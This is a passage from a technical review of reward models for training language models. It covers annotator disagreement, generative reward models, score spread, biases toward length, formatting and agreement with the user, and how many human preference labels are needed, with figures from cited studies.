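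The assumption of a shared scale is harder to defend, because annotators often disagree for reasons that the model treats as random error. Suppose 60 commuters all prefer summary A, which describes who can cross the bridge, and 40 local business owners all prefer summary B, which describes the effect on shops. The best fit is a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of A. The model would learn the same gap from 100 people who barely cared and split the same way. With β = 0.1 and a starting policy that writes A and B equally often, the best policy would write A about 58 times as often as B, so the business owners would almost never get the summary they all prefer.

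Some disagreements don't fit any set of scores. If three annotators rank three summaries A–B–D, B–D–A and D–A–B, then A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A, each by two votes to one. The model fits these votes best by giving all three summaries the same score.

A single annotator faces a similar conflict when one summary is more accurate and another is more complete. Oprea and Bâra observe that a preference label compresses several criteria into one choice. When Ziegler and colleagues labeled summaries themselves, they agreed with each other on the best of four only 61% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They doubted that averaging more labels would solve the problem, and suggested asking annotators to describe what was wrong with a summary instead.

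One defence of the Bradley–Terry model is that a developer with a single policy for everyone has to compromise, and maximising the share of people who prefer a response is a reasonable way to do so. This is fair as long as the annotators resemble the eventual readers. With 60 business owners and 40 commuters, the model would have ranked the same two summaries in the opposite order.

Other replies change the model. In *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the reward model estimates how much each objective, such as safety or helpfulness, matters for a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula is then applied to the combined score. This could help if people's priorities change with the question. It can't separate the commuters from the business owners, because the weights depend only on the prompt, which is the same for both groups. Liu and colleagues also trained on GPT-4's judgements, so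 their experiments are at best indirect evidence about human disagreement.

Mahan and colleagues have a language model predict the preference between two responses directly, without scoring each one. This can represent the cycle among A, B and D, but it still produces one probability for each pair, so a split between two groups looks the same as general indifference. Representing the groups would require knowing who gave each label, and would leave fewer labels for each group.

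### Reward models that write a judgement first

Mahan and colleagues propose a generative reward model, which keeps the language model's ability to write instead of using a score layer. Given a prompt and two responses, it outputs a token for the better one, and the probability of that token serves as the predicted preference. In another version, the model first writes out its reasoning, and a majority vote over 32 attempts determines the preferred response.

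To train the reasoning version, the researchers sampled several judgements of each pair and compared the verdicts with the preference labels. Training only on reasoning that led to the right verdict gave an accuracy of 67.4%, about the same as before. Training the model to favour that reasoning over reasoning that led to the wrong verdict raised accuracy to 73.9%. A Bradley–Terry model with the same starting point and data did about as well on this kind of comparison, but the generative models did much better on unfamiliar kinds. The generative models are slower because they have to write a paragraph, while a score layer needs only one pass through the text.

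A reward model can choose the right response for the wrong reasons. With two responses to choose from, a model that guesses is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever critique it wrote. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The model correctly preferred the first, but it praised that answer's structure and described both as factually correct, while the human critique pointed to historical errors in the second. By the researchers' measure, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques. The measure counts a critique as flawed if its main points differ too much from a human's, so it may penalise valid criticisms that the human didn't make.

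RM-NLHF uses human critiques to train a generative reward model by reinforcement learning. The model receives a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a correct one, with a bonus for a correct verdict if another language model finds that the main points of the model's critique match the human's. Few comparisons come with human critiques, so a second network is trained on those that do, using a squared-error loss, to predict the reward. It then supplies the bonus for the rest.

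A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way chose correctly 63.4% of the time on average across seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without the critique bonus. The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%. An existing 8-billion-parameter model with an ordinary score layer scored higher than both, at 68.7%. The benefit of the bonus looked larger in policy training. Four language models compared responses from two policies, and preferred the one trained on the RM-NLHF reward 52% of the time and the one trained without the critique bonus 39% of the time, with the rest ties.

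*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques in more detail. One network lists the points that a good critique of the two responses should make, and another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the critique's score is 2m/(2m + u + 2e), so an error counts twice as much as an omission. Three matched points, one missing and one incorrect would give 0.67. This score sets the bonus for a right verdict. If every attempt at a comparison gets the verdict wrong, all the rewards are zero and the reward model has nothing to learn from. It then revises one of its critiques using the marked list, without being shown the right answer.

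Li and colleagues trained on 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 without. They also reran RM-NLHF on the same data. The table gives the average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Starting model | Verdicts only | RM-NLHF | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 66.3% | 69.2% |
| Gemma3-12B | 67.4% | 67.2% | 70.3% |

RM-NLHF did almost no better here than training on verdicts alone, which suggests that its gains depend on the starting model or the data. EnGRICH gained about three points with both models. A policy trained on the Gemma version also scored 21.4 on Arena-Hard, compared with 19.2 with the verdict-only reward and 15.2 before training. In Arena-Hard, a language model grades responses to difficult requests.

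Accuracy rose as Li and colleagues increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000, but the human critiques may not account for all of the gain. A much stronger language model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned the critiques into the lists of points that EnGRICH learned from, and also marked the example critiques. Each additional human critique therefore also brought more of the stronger model's work into the training data.

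## Sensitivity: telling good text from better text

The usual view is that reward models are more sensitive to quality than handcrafted rewards. "Sensitive" can refer to three properties, and a reward can have one without the others. The table illustrates them with alternatives to summary A of the bridge story: "Mill Road bridge will close to cars for eleven weeks of repairs but stay open to cyclists and pedestrians."

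| Property | Text to compare with A | What a sensitive reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | C: "Mill Road bridge will close to cyclists and pedestrians for eleven weeks of repairs but stay open to cars." | Scores A higher |
| Spread | E: "Mill Road bridge will close for eleven weeks of repairs." | Scores A higher by a useful margin |
| Invariance | F: "For eleven weeks of repairs, Mill Road bridge will close to cars but stay open to cyclists and pedestrians." | Scores both about the same |

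C is false, so a reward that ranks well scores it below A, but the gap can be any size. E is true but leaves out who can still cross. A fluent policy will write many pairs like A and E, and if the reward gives them 0.51 and 0.49, training will barely favour A. F has the same content as A in a different order, so a reward that scores them very differently is responding to something most readers don't care about.

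With A as the reference, ROUGE-1 gives both C and F a perfect score. It doesn't penalize the harmless change in F, but it also can't rank A above C, which is false. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of words, so it responds to word order, but it scores the false C higher (0.94) than the true F (0.89).

### Ranking summaries

Böhm and colleagues tested ranking on 500 news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset. Each article had a reference summary and four summaries by summarisation systems. Five crowdworkers had rated the overall quality of each summary on a three-point scale from −1 to 1, giving about 12,500 ratings for 2,500 summaries. The researchers treated a summary's average rating as its true quality.

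Their reward model takes the article and the summary as input, without a reference summary. BERT, an early pretrained language model from Google, turns both texts into vectors, and a small network with one hidden layer turns the vectors into a score. Böhm and colleagues trained only the small network and left BERT unchanged, partly because they had so few summaries. They tried both the squared-error loss and the pairwise loss, for which they converted the ratings into comparisons. They then measured how well each reward agreed with human ratings on summaries not used in training.

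| Reward | Rank correlation with human ratings | Share of its "good" summaries that were good |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.290 | 39% |
| BLEU-3 (the best version of BLEU) | 0.317 | 41% |
| Similarity of sentence vectors to the reference | 0.329 | 42% |
| Learned, squared-error loss | 0.487 | 54% |
| Learned, pairwise loss | 0.505 | 56% |

A rank correlation of 1 means the reward ranks the summaries in the same order as people do, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, 0.290 corresponds to ordering about three pairs in five correctly, and 0.505 to about two in three. In the last column, a summary counts as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and among the best two for its article. More than half of the summaries that ROUGE-1 picked out as good did not meet this definition.

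Much of the improvement came from BERT. With two older ways of encoding text in its place, the same kind of small network reached only 0.318 and 0.354 with the pairwise loss, little better than BLEU. The best model without BERT reached 0.396. An earlier reward model built on hand-designed features, retrained on the same ratings, reached 0.175, which was worse than ROUGE. Human labels were therefore not enough on their own, and were most useful when a pretrained network had already learned to represent the differences between the texts.

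The comparison is slightly artificial for the overlap metrics because one of the five summaries was the reference, which matches itself perfectly. This helped the metrics if raters liked the reference and hurt them if they didn't. Even so, the gap between 0.317 and 0.505 is large, and the learned reward scored summaries without a reference, which is harder. For these news summaries, the learned reward is more sensitive in the sense that it ranks them better, although it still put about a third of pairs in the wrong order.

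### A good metric and a good reward

Böhm and colleagues were trying to build a reward rather than an evaluation metric. A reward mainly has to pick out the best texts and can be specific to one task, while a metric should work for texts of every quality and for several types of summary and genres.

Summaries with the highest possible human rating had about the same average ROUGE-2 score as summaries with lower ratings, while the learned reward's scores rose with the human ratings.

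A reward must still give bad texts low scores. Correlation on a fixed set of summaries is a poor test of this, because the set may not contain the kinds of bad text that a policy learns to generate.

### Training on the learned reward

Böhm and colleagues then used their learned reward to train two summarisers. One was an existing system that selects sentences from the article and rewrites them. Its developers had trained the sentence selector on ROUGE-L. Böhm and colleagues retrained it on the learned reward and left the rewriter unchanged. Three people compared the two versions on 20 articles, rating each summary from 1 to 3.

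| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Human rating | Articles on which it was rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

The learned reward produced summaries with lower ROUGE scores but higher human ratings than the ROUGE reward did. The difference in ratings is statistically significant (p = 0.0057), but 20 articles is a small sample. Böhm and colleagues also made the learned-reward version, but not the ROUGE version, stop adding sentences once the summary was 1.2 times as long as the reference, so a handcrafted rule controlled its length. Part of the improvement came from less repetition. Six of the ROUGE version's summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the learned-reward version's.

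The second summariser only extracted sentences. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles at 2.52 on average, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two systems trained on ROUGE. The system with the lowest human rating had the highest ROUGE scores of the three. These ratings are weaker evidence for the learned reward, because the three systems had different designs and the new one also received a handcrafted bonus of 0.5 for each of the article's first three sentences it selected. News articles usually begin with the most important facts, so the bonus was probably a good guide to quality by itself, and its effect on the ratings can't be separated from that of the learned reward. The researchers chose the size of the bonus by looking at summaries produced with values from 0.1 to 0.9.

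### Spreading the scores

A correlation with human rankings takes no account of the size of the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that these gaps can determine how fast a policy learns. They measure the gaps with the reward variance, which for a prompt x and policy π is

Var[r(x, y)] = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²], with y and y′ drawn independently from π.

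Suppose the policy writes only A and E, each half the time. A reward that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a variance of 0.16, while one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49 has a variance of 0.0001. Both rank the pair correctly. But in the REINFORCE step, A's reward is 0.4 above the average in the first case and only 0.01 above it in the second.

Razin and colleagues first put all rewards on the same scale, because multiplying every score by ten would also widen the gap. On that scale, a small gap between A and E means that most of the reward's range reflects other differences, such as whether text is fluent or gibberish.

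They proved that the time the policy needs to gain a given amount of reward is at least proportional to the average variance raised to the power −1/3. In the example, the variance differs by a factor of 1,600, so this minimum time is about 12 times longer with the smaller variance. When the variance is small, the gradient that moves the policy is also small, and the proof shows that its rate of change is small too, so it cannot grow quickly once training begins.

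Two further results follow for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible response. Training can be arbitrarily slow with a reward that ranks every pair correctly, and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one good response far above all the others. The best reward also depends on the policy, because only texts the policy is likely to write contribute to the variance. For example, a reward that separates fluent text from garbled text could greatly improve a policy that often writes garbled text, but barely improve one that already writes fluently.

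Razin and colleagues tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward, a stand-in for what people want. They fitted five reward models to its preferences, using different mixtures of responses from Pythia and from other models. They also made a copy of the gold reward that kept its ranking but shrank the gaps between scores. The table shows three of the five fitted models and both versions of the gold reward.

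| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted to half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted to other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The version with smaller gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did, even though the researchers measured improvement with the gold reward. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on a fitted reward model could work better than training on the gold reward. Across the rewards, variance correlated with improvement after one pass at 0.83. The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly, at 0.94.

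Accuracy alone correlated negatively with improvement, but this is weak evidence about reward models in general, because the comparison covers only a handful of rewards and the researchers deliberately made one of the perfectly accurate ones slow to learn from. Accuracy mattered more later in training, when policies trained on the fitted models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse. In a separate test of four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and did not produce the best policy by the gold reward.

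The problem also depends on how developers use the scores. Best-of-n sampling keeps whichever response scores highest, so the size of the gap doesn't matter and a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal. Razin and colleagues ran the experiments in the table with a variant of REINFORCE that doesn't rescale the scores for each prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative, divides each prompt's scores by their standard deviation. With only A and E to compare, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 would move the policy as much as 0.9 and 0.1. This should reduce the effect of low variance, but it also magnifies meaningless differences between responses of equal quality.

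Learning a reward therefore doesn't guarantee that its scores will be spread out. Handcrafted rewards also differ in spread. A format rule has no variance once every response passes it, while ROUGE-1 usually has plenty. With A as the reference, ROUGE-1 gives E 0.69 and gives D, the accurate paraphrase that mentions people on foot and bicycles, only 0.37. That gap is wide enough to train a policy quickly, but toward the worse text, E.

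A reward model should give similar scores to equally good answers. *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, tests this with 102 questions that have several equally good answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among right answers. Leading models scored between 67 and 91 out of 100. A reward that arbitrarily preferred "red" to "green" would train the policy to answer "red" every time. For stories and advice, the same fault would reduce variety without improving quality.

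### Subtle errors and attractive formatting

In Böhm's data, summaries of the same article came from different systems and could differ in many ways. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives reward models the harder task of detecting a single substantive error. One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, which is both alive and dead until someone looks. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer that called this quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same answer with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

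For most of the benchmark, the researchers used GPT-4o to write both the right and the wrong responses, so that differences in style between writers would not reveal which was right. They then made three versions of each response: a short one, a detailed one, and a detailed one with formatting such as headings and bold type. They compared right and wrong responses in every combination of styles to measure how much a reward model's accuracy depended on style. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

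| Reward model | Right response more elaborate | Same style | Wrong response more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork had the highest average of the nearly 40 models tested, but it did slightly worse than guessing when the wrong response was more elaborate. SOLAR, a chat model used as a reward model, had the opposite bias and did best when the right response was plainer. Its accuracy varied with style by about 12 points, compared with 25 for Nemotron and 42 for Skywork. Even when both responses had the same style, each of the three models was wrong on more than a quarter of pairs.

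These figures only partly concern open-ended writing, because just 129 of the benchmark's 1,327 prompts come from general conversation. The rest test maths, code and safety. Even in the conversations, the wrong response contains a factual error, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a reward model can identify the better of two accurate stories. Benchmark scores are also only tentatively linked to the performance of policies trained on the reward models. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07), using only four reward models.

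Newer models have improved on some of these tests. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a generative reward model to list the differences between two responses and mark each one as material or immaterial before judging which response is better. Length and decorative formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 76.1% on *RM-Bench*, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4o, so a model can learn to give style less weight. On the conversation prompts it scored 73.1%, which means it still chose the wrong response in about a quarter of the pairs.

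*RewardBench 2* is harder in another way, because the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, and guessing is right only 25% of the time. Most of its 1,865 prompts are real user requests that had not appeared in earlier tests. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original *RewardBench*. The best model that Malik and colleagues list averaged 84.1%, but results varied widely by domain.

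| Domain | Accuracy of the best model overall |
|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 98.4% |
| Factual accuracy | 84.6% |
| Following precise instructions | 66.3% |

The high score for staying on topic comes from general requests, including writing tasks, but the wrong responses there are off-topic or otherwise fail to answer the prompt. The score is therefore good evidence that reward models can tell good text from bad, but weaker evidence that they can tell good text from better. The low score is for instructions such as answering without the letter "u". Short programs checked which responses complied, so a handcrafted function can be perfectly sensitive to this aspect of quality, while the best reward model got one prompt in three wrong.

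### Rewording the same text

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests invariance by changing the pairs in *RewardBench* in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. In one example, the prompt asks for two ocean animal species. The better response is "Dolphin and shark." and the worse one is a sentence listing three animals. A paraphrase rewords the prompt and both responses, turning the better one into "Shark and dolphin." A change like this reversed the preference of one of the best reward models on the original benchmark.

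The researchers also trained their own reward model in the usual way and measured its accuracy before and after the changes. On ordinary conversations, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on average over all the changes, and paraphrases alone lowered it by 5.0 points. On conversations with subtler differences, the average fell from 70.6% to 54.1%, and paraphrases alone lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. The paraphrase figures are more relevant to writing tasks, because some of the other changes are unlikely to occur in practice, such as surrounding every text with ten quotation marks or encoding the prompt in a simple cipher.

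One result suggests that reward models can earn high benchmark scores partly by recognising the format of correct answers. In the maths questions of the original *RewardBench*, the right solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%.

Part of this fault is easy to correct. Wu and colleagues generated a paraphrase ỹ of each training response y and used the loss

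(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

where s is the human rating and α controls how strongly training penalises different scores for the two wordings. With α = 10, the average fall in accuracy on ordinary conversations shrank from 15.3 to 7.9 points. The model also improved on changes it had not trained on. Its accuracy on the unchanged pairs fell from 93.6% to 90.5%, however, and paraphrases of the subtler conversations still cost it 6.4 points. A language model that compared the best of 64 responses chosen by each reward usually favoured those chosen by the more robust one.

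### Length, hedging and agreement

Length is the best-known irrelevant feature. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention (2026)* treats it as one of five style biases, which also include the numbers of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold markers. Handcrafted rewards can have a length bias too. Böhm and colleagues cite evidence that longer summaries get higher ROUGE scores within the range of 50 to 110 tokens.

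In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured length bias in five reward models. They took a set of school maths problems, each with a correct answer of about 170 words and a wrong one of about 180, and had a language model expand each correct answer to nearly 480 words. A reward model with no length bias would prefer the correct answer equally often before and after the expansion.

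| Reward model | Chose the short correct answer | Chose the long correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The oldest model did no better than guessing when the answers had similar lengths, but strongly favoured a correct answer that was much longer. The newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had chosen training data to discourage a preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected. A reader might reasonably prefer the short correct answer to the long one, but not a wrong answer to a correct one.

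Fein and colleagues reduced length bias without retraining. They averaged the difference between a reward model's internal vectors for long and short answers, then removed that direction from each answer's vector before the model scored it. This raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on long correct answers from 56.2% to 75.5%, while average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* across the five models fell by less than one point. A similar correction worked for hedging. Without it, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6 points on average.

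The bias towards agreeing with the user was harder to correct. The researchers took questions that a reward model got right and added a user's incorrect answer to the prompt. The five models then favoured the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a single direction could not solve this without also making the models less likely to agree with users who were right. Fein and colleagues also found weak correlations, averaging around 0.1, between rewards and how closely a text resembled the style of a particular language model. Most of their tests used questions with known answers, so these biases could be larger or smaller for stories or advice.

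Deciding which changes are irrelevant is also difficult. A longer answer may contain more information, and *Reward Bias Substitution (2026)* argues that some of the correlation between length and reward reflects real quality. Earlier work that it cites found that the effect of length on reward levels off after about 100 tokens. Removing all correlation with length would therefore make a reward less sensitive to completeness, and it might no longer prefer A to E. The paper also warns that correcting one bias can redirect training toward another, especially under heavy optimisation.

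Annotators can be biased, and a reward model that predicts their choices well will learn their biases too. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) fitted standard reward models to preference labels with a deliberate gender bias. The models largely reproduced the bias, so predicting those labels more accurately would have made the reward worse.

The claim that reward models are more sensitive is only partly true if sensitivity includes ignoring differences that don't affect quality. Reward models can give a high score to a good paraphrase that shares few words with any reference, which overlap metrics can't do. But their scores can also change with bold type, a confident tone or the user's opinion. The user's opinion doesn't affect ROUGE with a correct reference, because ROUGE's formula doesn't include the prompt.

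## How many human labels are needed

The usual case for reward models is that a small set of human feedback is enough to fit one. "Small" could mean few judgements, few different prompts, or a low cost compared with writing reference answers, and the same dataset can be small in one sense and large in another. For example, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, improved a translation system with ratings of only 800 translations, two for each of 400 source sentences. But 16 people rated them, and 200 of the translations came up twice, which makes up to 16,000 judgements.

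A large set of judgements is less useful if it covers only a few prompts. Ranking nine summaries of the bridge story gives 36 comparisons, but a reward model can't learn from them what to leave out when summarising a football report.

Making one judgement usually takes less time than writing one reference, but a reward model may need many more judgements than ROUGE needs references. If comparing two summaries takes two minutes and writing one takes ten, 60,000 comparisons take 2,000 hours, enough time to write 12,000 summaries. A developer can also reuse a reference, because ROUGE can score any number of new summaries against it. Feedback clearly saves time only if few labels are needed or good references are very hard to write.

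Counts also depend on what a study treats as one label. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, count 64,832 judgements in OpenAI's Reddit dataset, fewer than Huang and colleagues used. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations with a chatbot, 34,000 comparisons make up 20% of the data (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*). SHP, a dataset of answers on Reddit, has 385,000 pairs (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*). The largest set here, with 26 million pairs, was used to train Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent family of general-purpose reward models (Puri and Prakash, 2026, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*).

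| Study or dataset | Texts | One label | Number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Translations | One person's rating from 1 to 5 | Up to 16,000, on 800 translations |
| Böhm and colleagues | News summaries | One person's rating on a three-point scale | 12,500, on 2,500 summaries |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Story continuations and summaries | Best of four | 5,000 for a style, up to 60,000 for summaries |
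| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit summaries | Better of two | 64,832 |
| InstructGPT | Responses to instructions | Ranking of four to nine | About 33,000 |
| HH-RLHF | Chatbot replies | Better of two | About 170,000 |
| SHP | Answers on Reddit | Better of two, inferred from readers' votes | 385,000 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Chatbot responses | Better of two, with language models doing much of the curation | 26 million |

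Splitting InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings into pairs would give roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, more than the Reddit dataset contains, although there are fewer rankings than Reddit comparisons.

### Ratings of 800 translations

Kreutzer and colleagues started with a German-to-English translation system trained on 5.9 million general sentence pairs. They wanted to adapt it to TED talks without using reference translations. For each of 400 sentences from the talks, they took one translation by a general system and one by a system already adapted to the talks, choosing pairs in which the two translations were similar in length but different in quality. University students fluent in both languages judged the translations without seeing a reference. Sixteen rated single translations from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), while 14 others picked the better of two or stated no preference.

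The table shows how well they agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Task | Between raters | Same rater, second time |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Ratings, adjusted for each rater's habits | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Better of two | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Adjusted ratings, 8 most consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Better of two, 5 most consistent raters | 0.39 | 0.73 |

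The students agreed with each other about equally often when comparing and when rating, although comparisons are supposed to be easier. They repeated their own choices more reliably when comparing, but the difference was not statistically significant. Researchers can correct ratings for strict and generous raters by subtracting each person's average and dividing by the spread of their ratings, but there was no equivalent correction for comparisons.

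The researchers then fitted one reward model to the adjusted ratings, averaged over the raters, and another to the comparisons. Neither model started from a pretrained language model. To keep the models from memorising the few human labels, the researchers added 90,000 translations of other texts, labelled with their BLEU scores. About four in five training batches came from these translations, so much of the learned reward's training still relied on a handcrafted metric.

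Finally, they trained the translation system with REINFORCE and measured its BLEU score on other TED talks.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (the general system) | 27.0 |
| The 800 ratings used directly, without a reward model | 27.5 |
| Reward model fitted to comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reward model fitted to ratings | 28.1 |
| Reward model fitted to BLEU scores of the same 800 translations | 28.2 |
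| Overlap with a reference, computed for every new translation | 32.5 |

Using the ratings raised BLEU by 1.1 points. They helped more with a reward model than without one, because the model could score new translations. Reference translations, where they exist, helped far more than ratings. However, the comparison favours references because BLEU measures overlap with them, and no human judged the final translations.

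Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that the reliability of feedback limits what a system can learn from it. They base this mainly on an earlier failure, in which training on 148,000 star ratings from an online shop's users, covering about 70,000 translated product titles, gave disappointing results. Training on the 800 carefully rated translations worked better. The ratings also worked better than the comparisons, after the adjustment had made the ratings slightly more reliable.

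However, one of their tests suggests that unreliable ratings were no longer the main limit. Keeping only the eight most consistent raters nearly doubled agreement, from 0.28 to 0.51, but BLEU stayed at 28.1. This may be partly because averaging 16 people's ratings had already removed much of the noise. Replacing the ratings with the BLEU scores of the same translations, which contain no human noise, raised the result by only 0.1. Reliable labels may be necessary, but 800 translations seem to have been too few to gain much more, however well people rated them.

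### Agreement and close calls

Gooding and Mansoor used the Reddit summaries to study reliability. OpenAI's annotators agreed on about 72% of comparisons. Taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement to 77%, at three times the cost. OpenAI's researchers agreed on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% after discussing them. Many of the disagreements probably came from one person missing something rather than from a difference in taste.

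To find out which comparisons are most useful, Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each, using pairs that more than one annotator had judged. One set had the pairs with the highest agreement, one had those with the lowest, one had a balanced mix, and one was random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The model trained on the low-agreement set was clearly the least accurate, and the one trained on the mixed set was the most accurate.

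A reward model learns little from pairs that divide the annotators almost evenly, because the labels are close to random. One pair in the data split the annotators 11 to 11. Unanimous pairs are limited for a different reason: the worse summary is often so bad that a crude feature such as broken grammar is enough to identify it.

The researchers also compared each model's scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlations.

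| Reward | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The model fitted to low-agreement pairs did worse than ROUGE-1 on all four qualities. Gooding and Mansoor recommend the mixed set, but the model fitted to it was poor at factual consistency, scoring below even ROUGE-1. The random set gave the best average, 0.63, so a developer who cares about all four qualities could sample at random. With good labels, 2,000 comparisons were enough to beat ROUGE-1 on news summaries, even though the reward models were trained on Reddit posts.

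### Why some preferences need fewer labels

A comparison provides at most one bit of information, so identifying one scoring rule among M candidates takes at least log₂ M comparisons. That is about 10 for a thousand rules and 20 for a million. A network with billions of random parameters could represent far more than a million rules, and many of them would fit a few thousand labels by chance. A pretrained network learns rules that combine its existing features much more easily than arbitrary ones, which leaves fewer plausible rules to distinguish with the labels.

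Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, provide some evidence for this. They trained reward models on 1,000 human comparisons, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. One version trained all 8 billion parameters, while another left the language model unchanged and trained only a small network on top of its vectors. Each reward model then picked the best of 16 responses, and a stronger reward model scored the picks. On chatbot conversations, the small network scored 1.43 and full training scored 1.49. On Reddit summaries, the scores were 0.78 for the small network and 0.69 for full training. Most of what the reward model needed was therefore already in the vectors. Pretraining doesn't remove the need for labels, though. In OpenAI's simulated experiments, reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

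A simple style is one of the easiest things to learn from few labels. Ziegler and colleagues got good results with 5,000 comparisons when making stories more positive or more descriptive. Style runs through the whole text, so almost every comparison provides information about it. Annotators can also judge it from the text alone, and a pretrained network already represents it.

Faithfulness to an article is harder to learn. The reward model has to check each claim in the summary against the source, and many pairs of summaries do not differ in accuracy. If one pair in twenty does, the model can learn faithfulness from 250 of 5,000 comparisons, and those help only if annotators notice the error. Summary C of the bridge story is false but as fluent as A, so a hurried annotator might choose between them at random.

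Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, analyses this problem mathematically. A pair can split annotators evenly because the two responses are about equally good or because the difference is hard to see. Xing models the log odds of choosing one response over another as

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in quality that a careful reader would find, β is how much attention the annotator pays to it, and η is a bias towards something else, such as longer answers. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model has only one number for all of this, so it treats a large difference that people overlook as a small difference.

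If there is no bias, and a developer wants at most a 5% chance of error in deciding which of two responses is better, the number of labels needed depends on the annotators' attention, β. When βΔ has magnitude 1, annotators choose correctly 73% of the time, and Xing's bound requires at least 4 labels. With a tenth as much attention, they choose correctly 52.5% of the time, and the minimum rises to 325. When β is small, the number of labels needed grows with 1/β². A reward model can pool labels from many prompts, so it doesn't need 325 for every pair, but the total still depends on how attentive the annotators are. Labels from people with time to check the article could be more useful than a larger number of quick ones.

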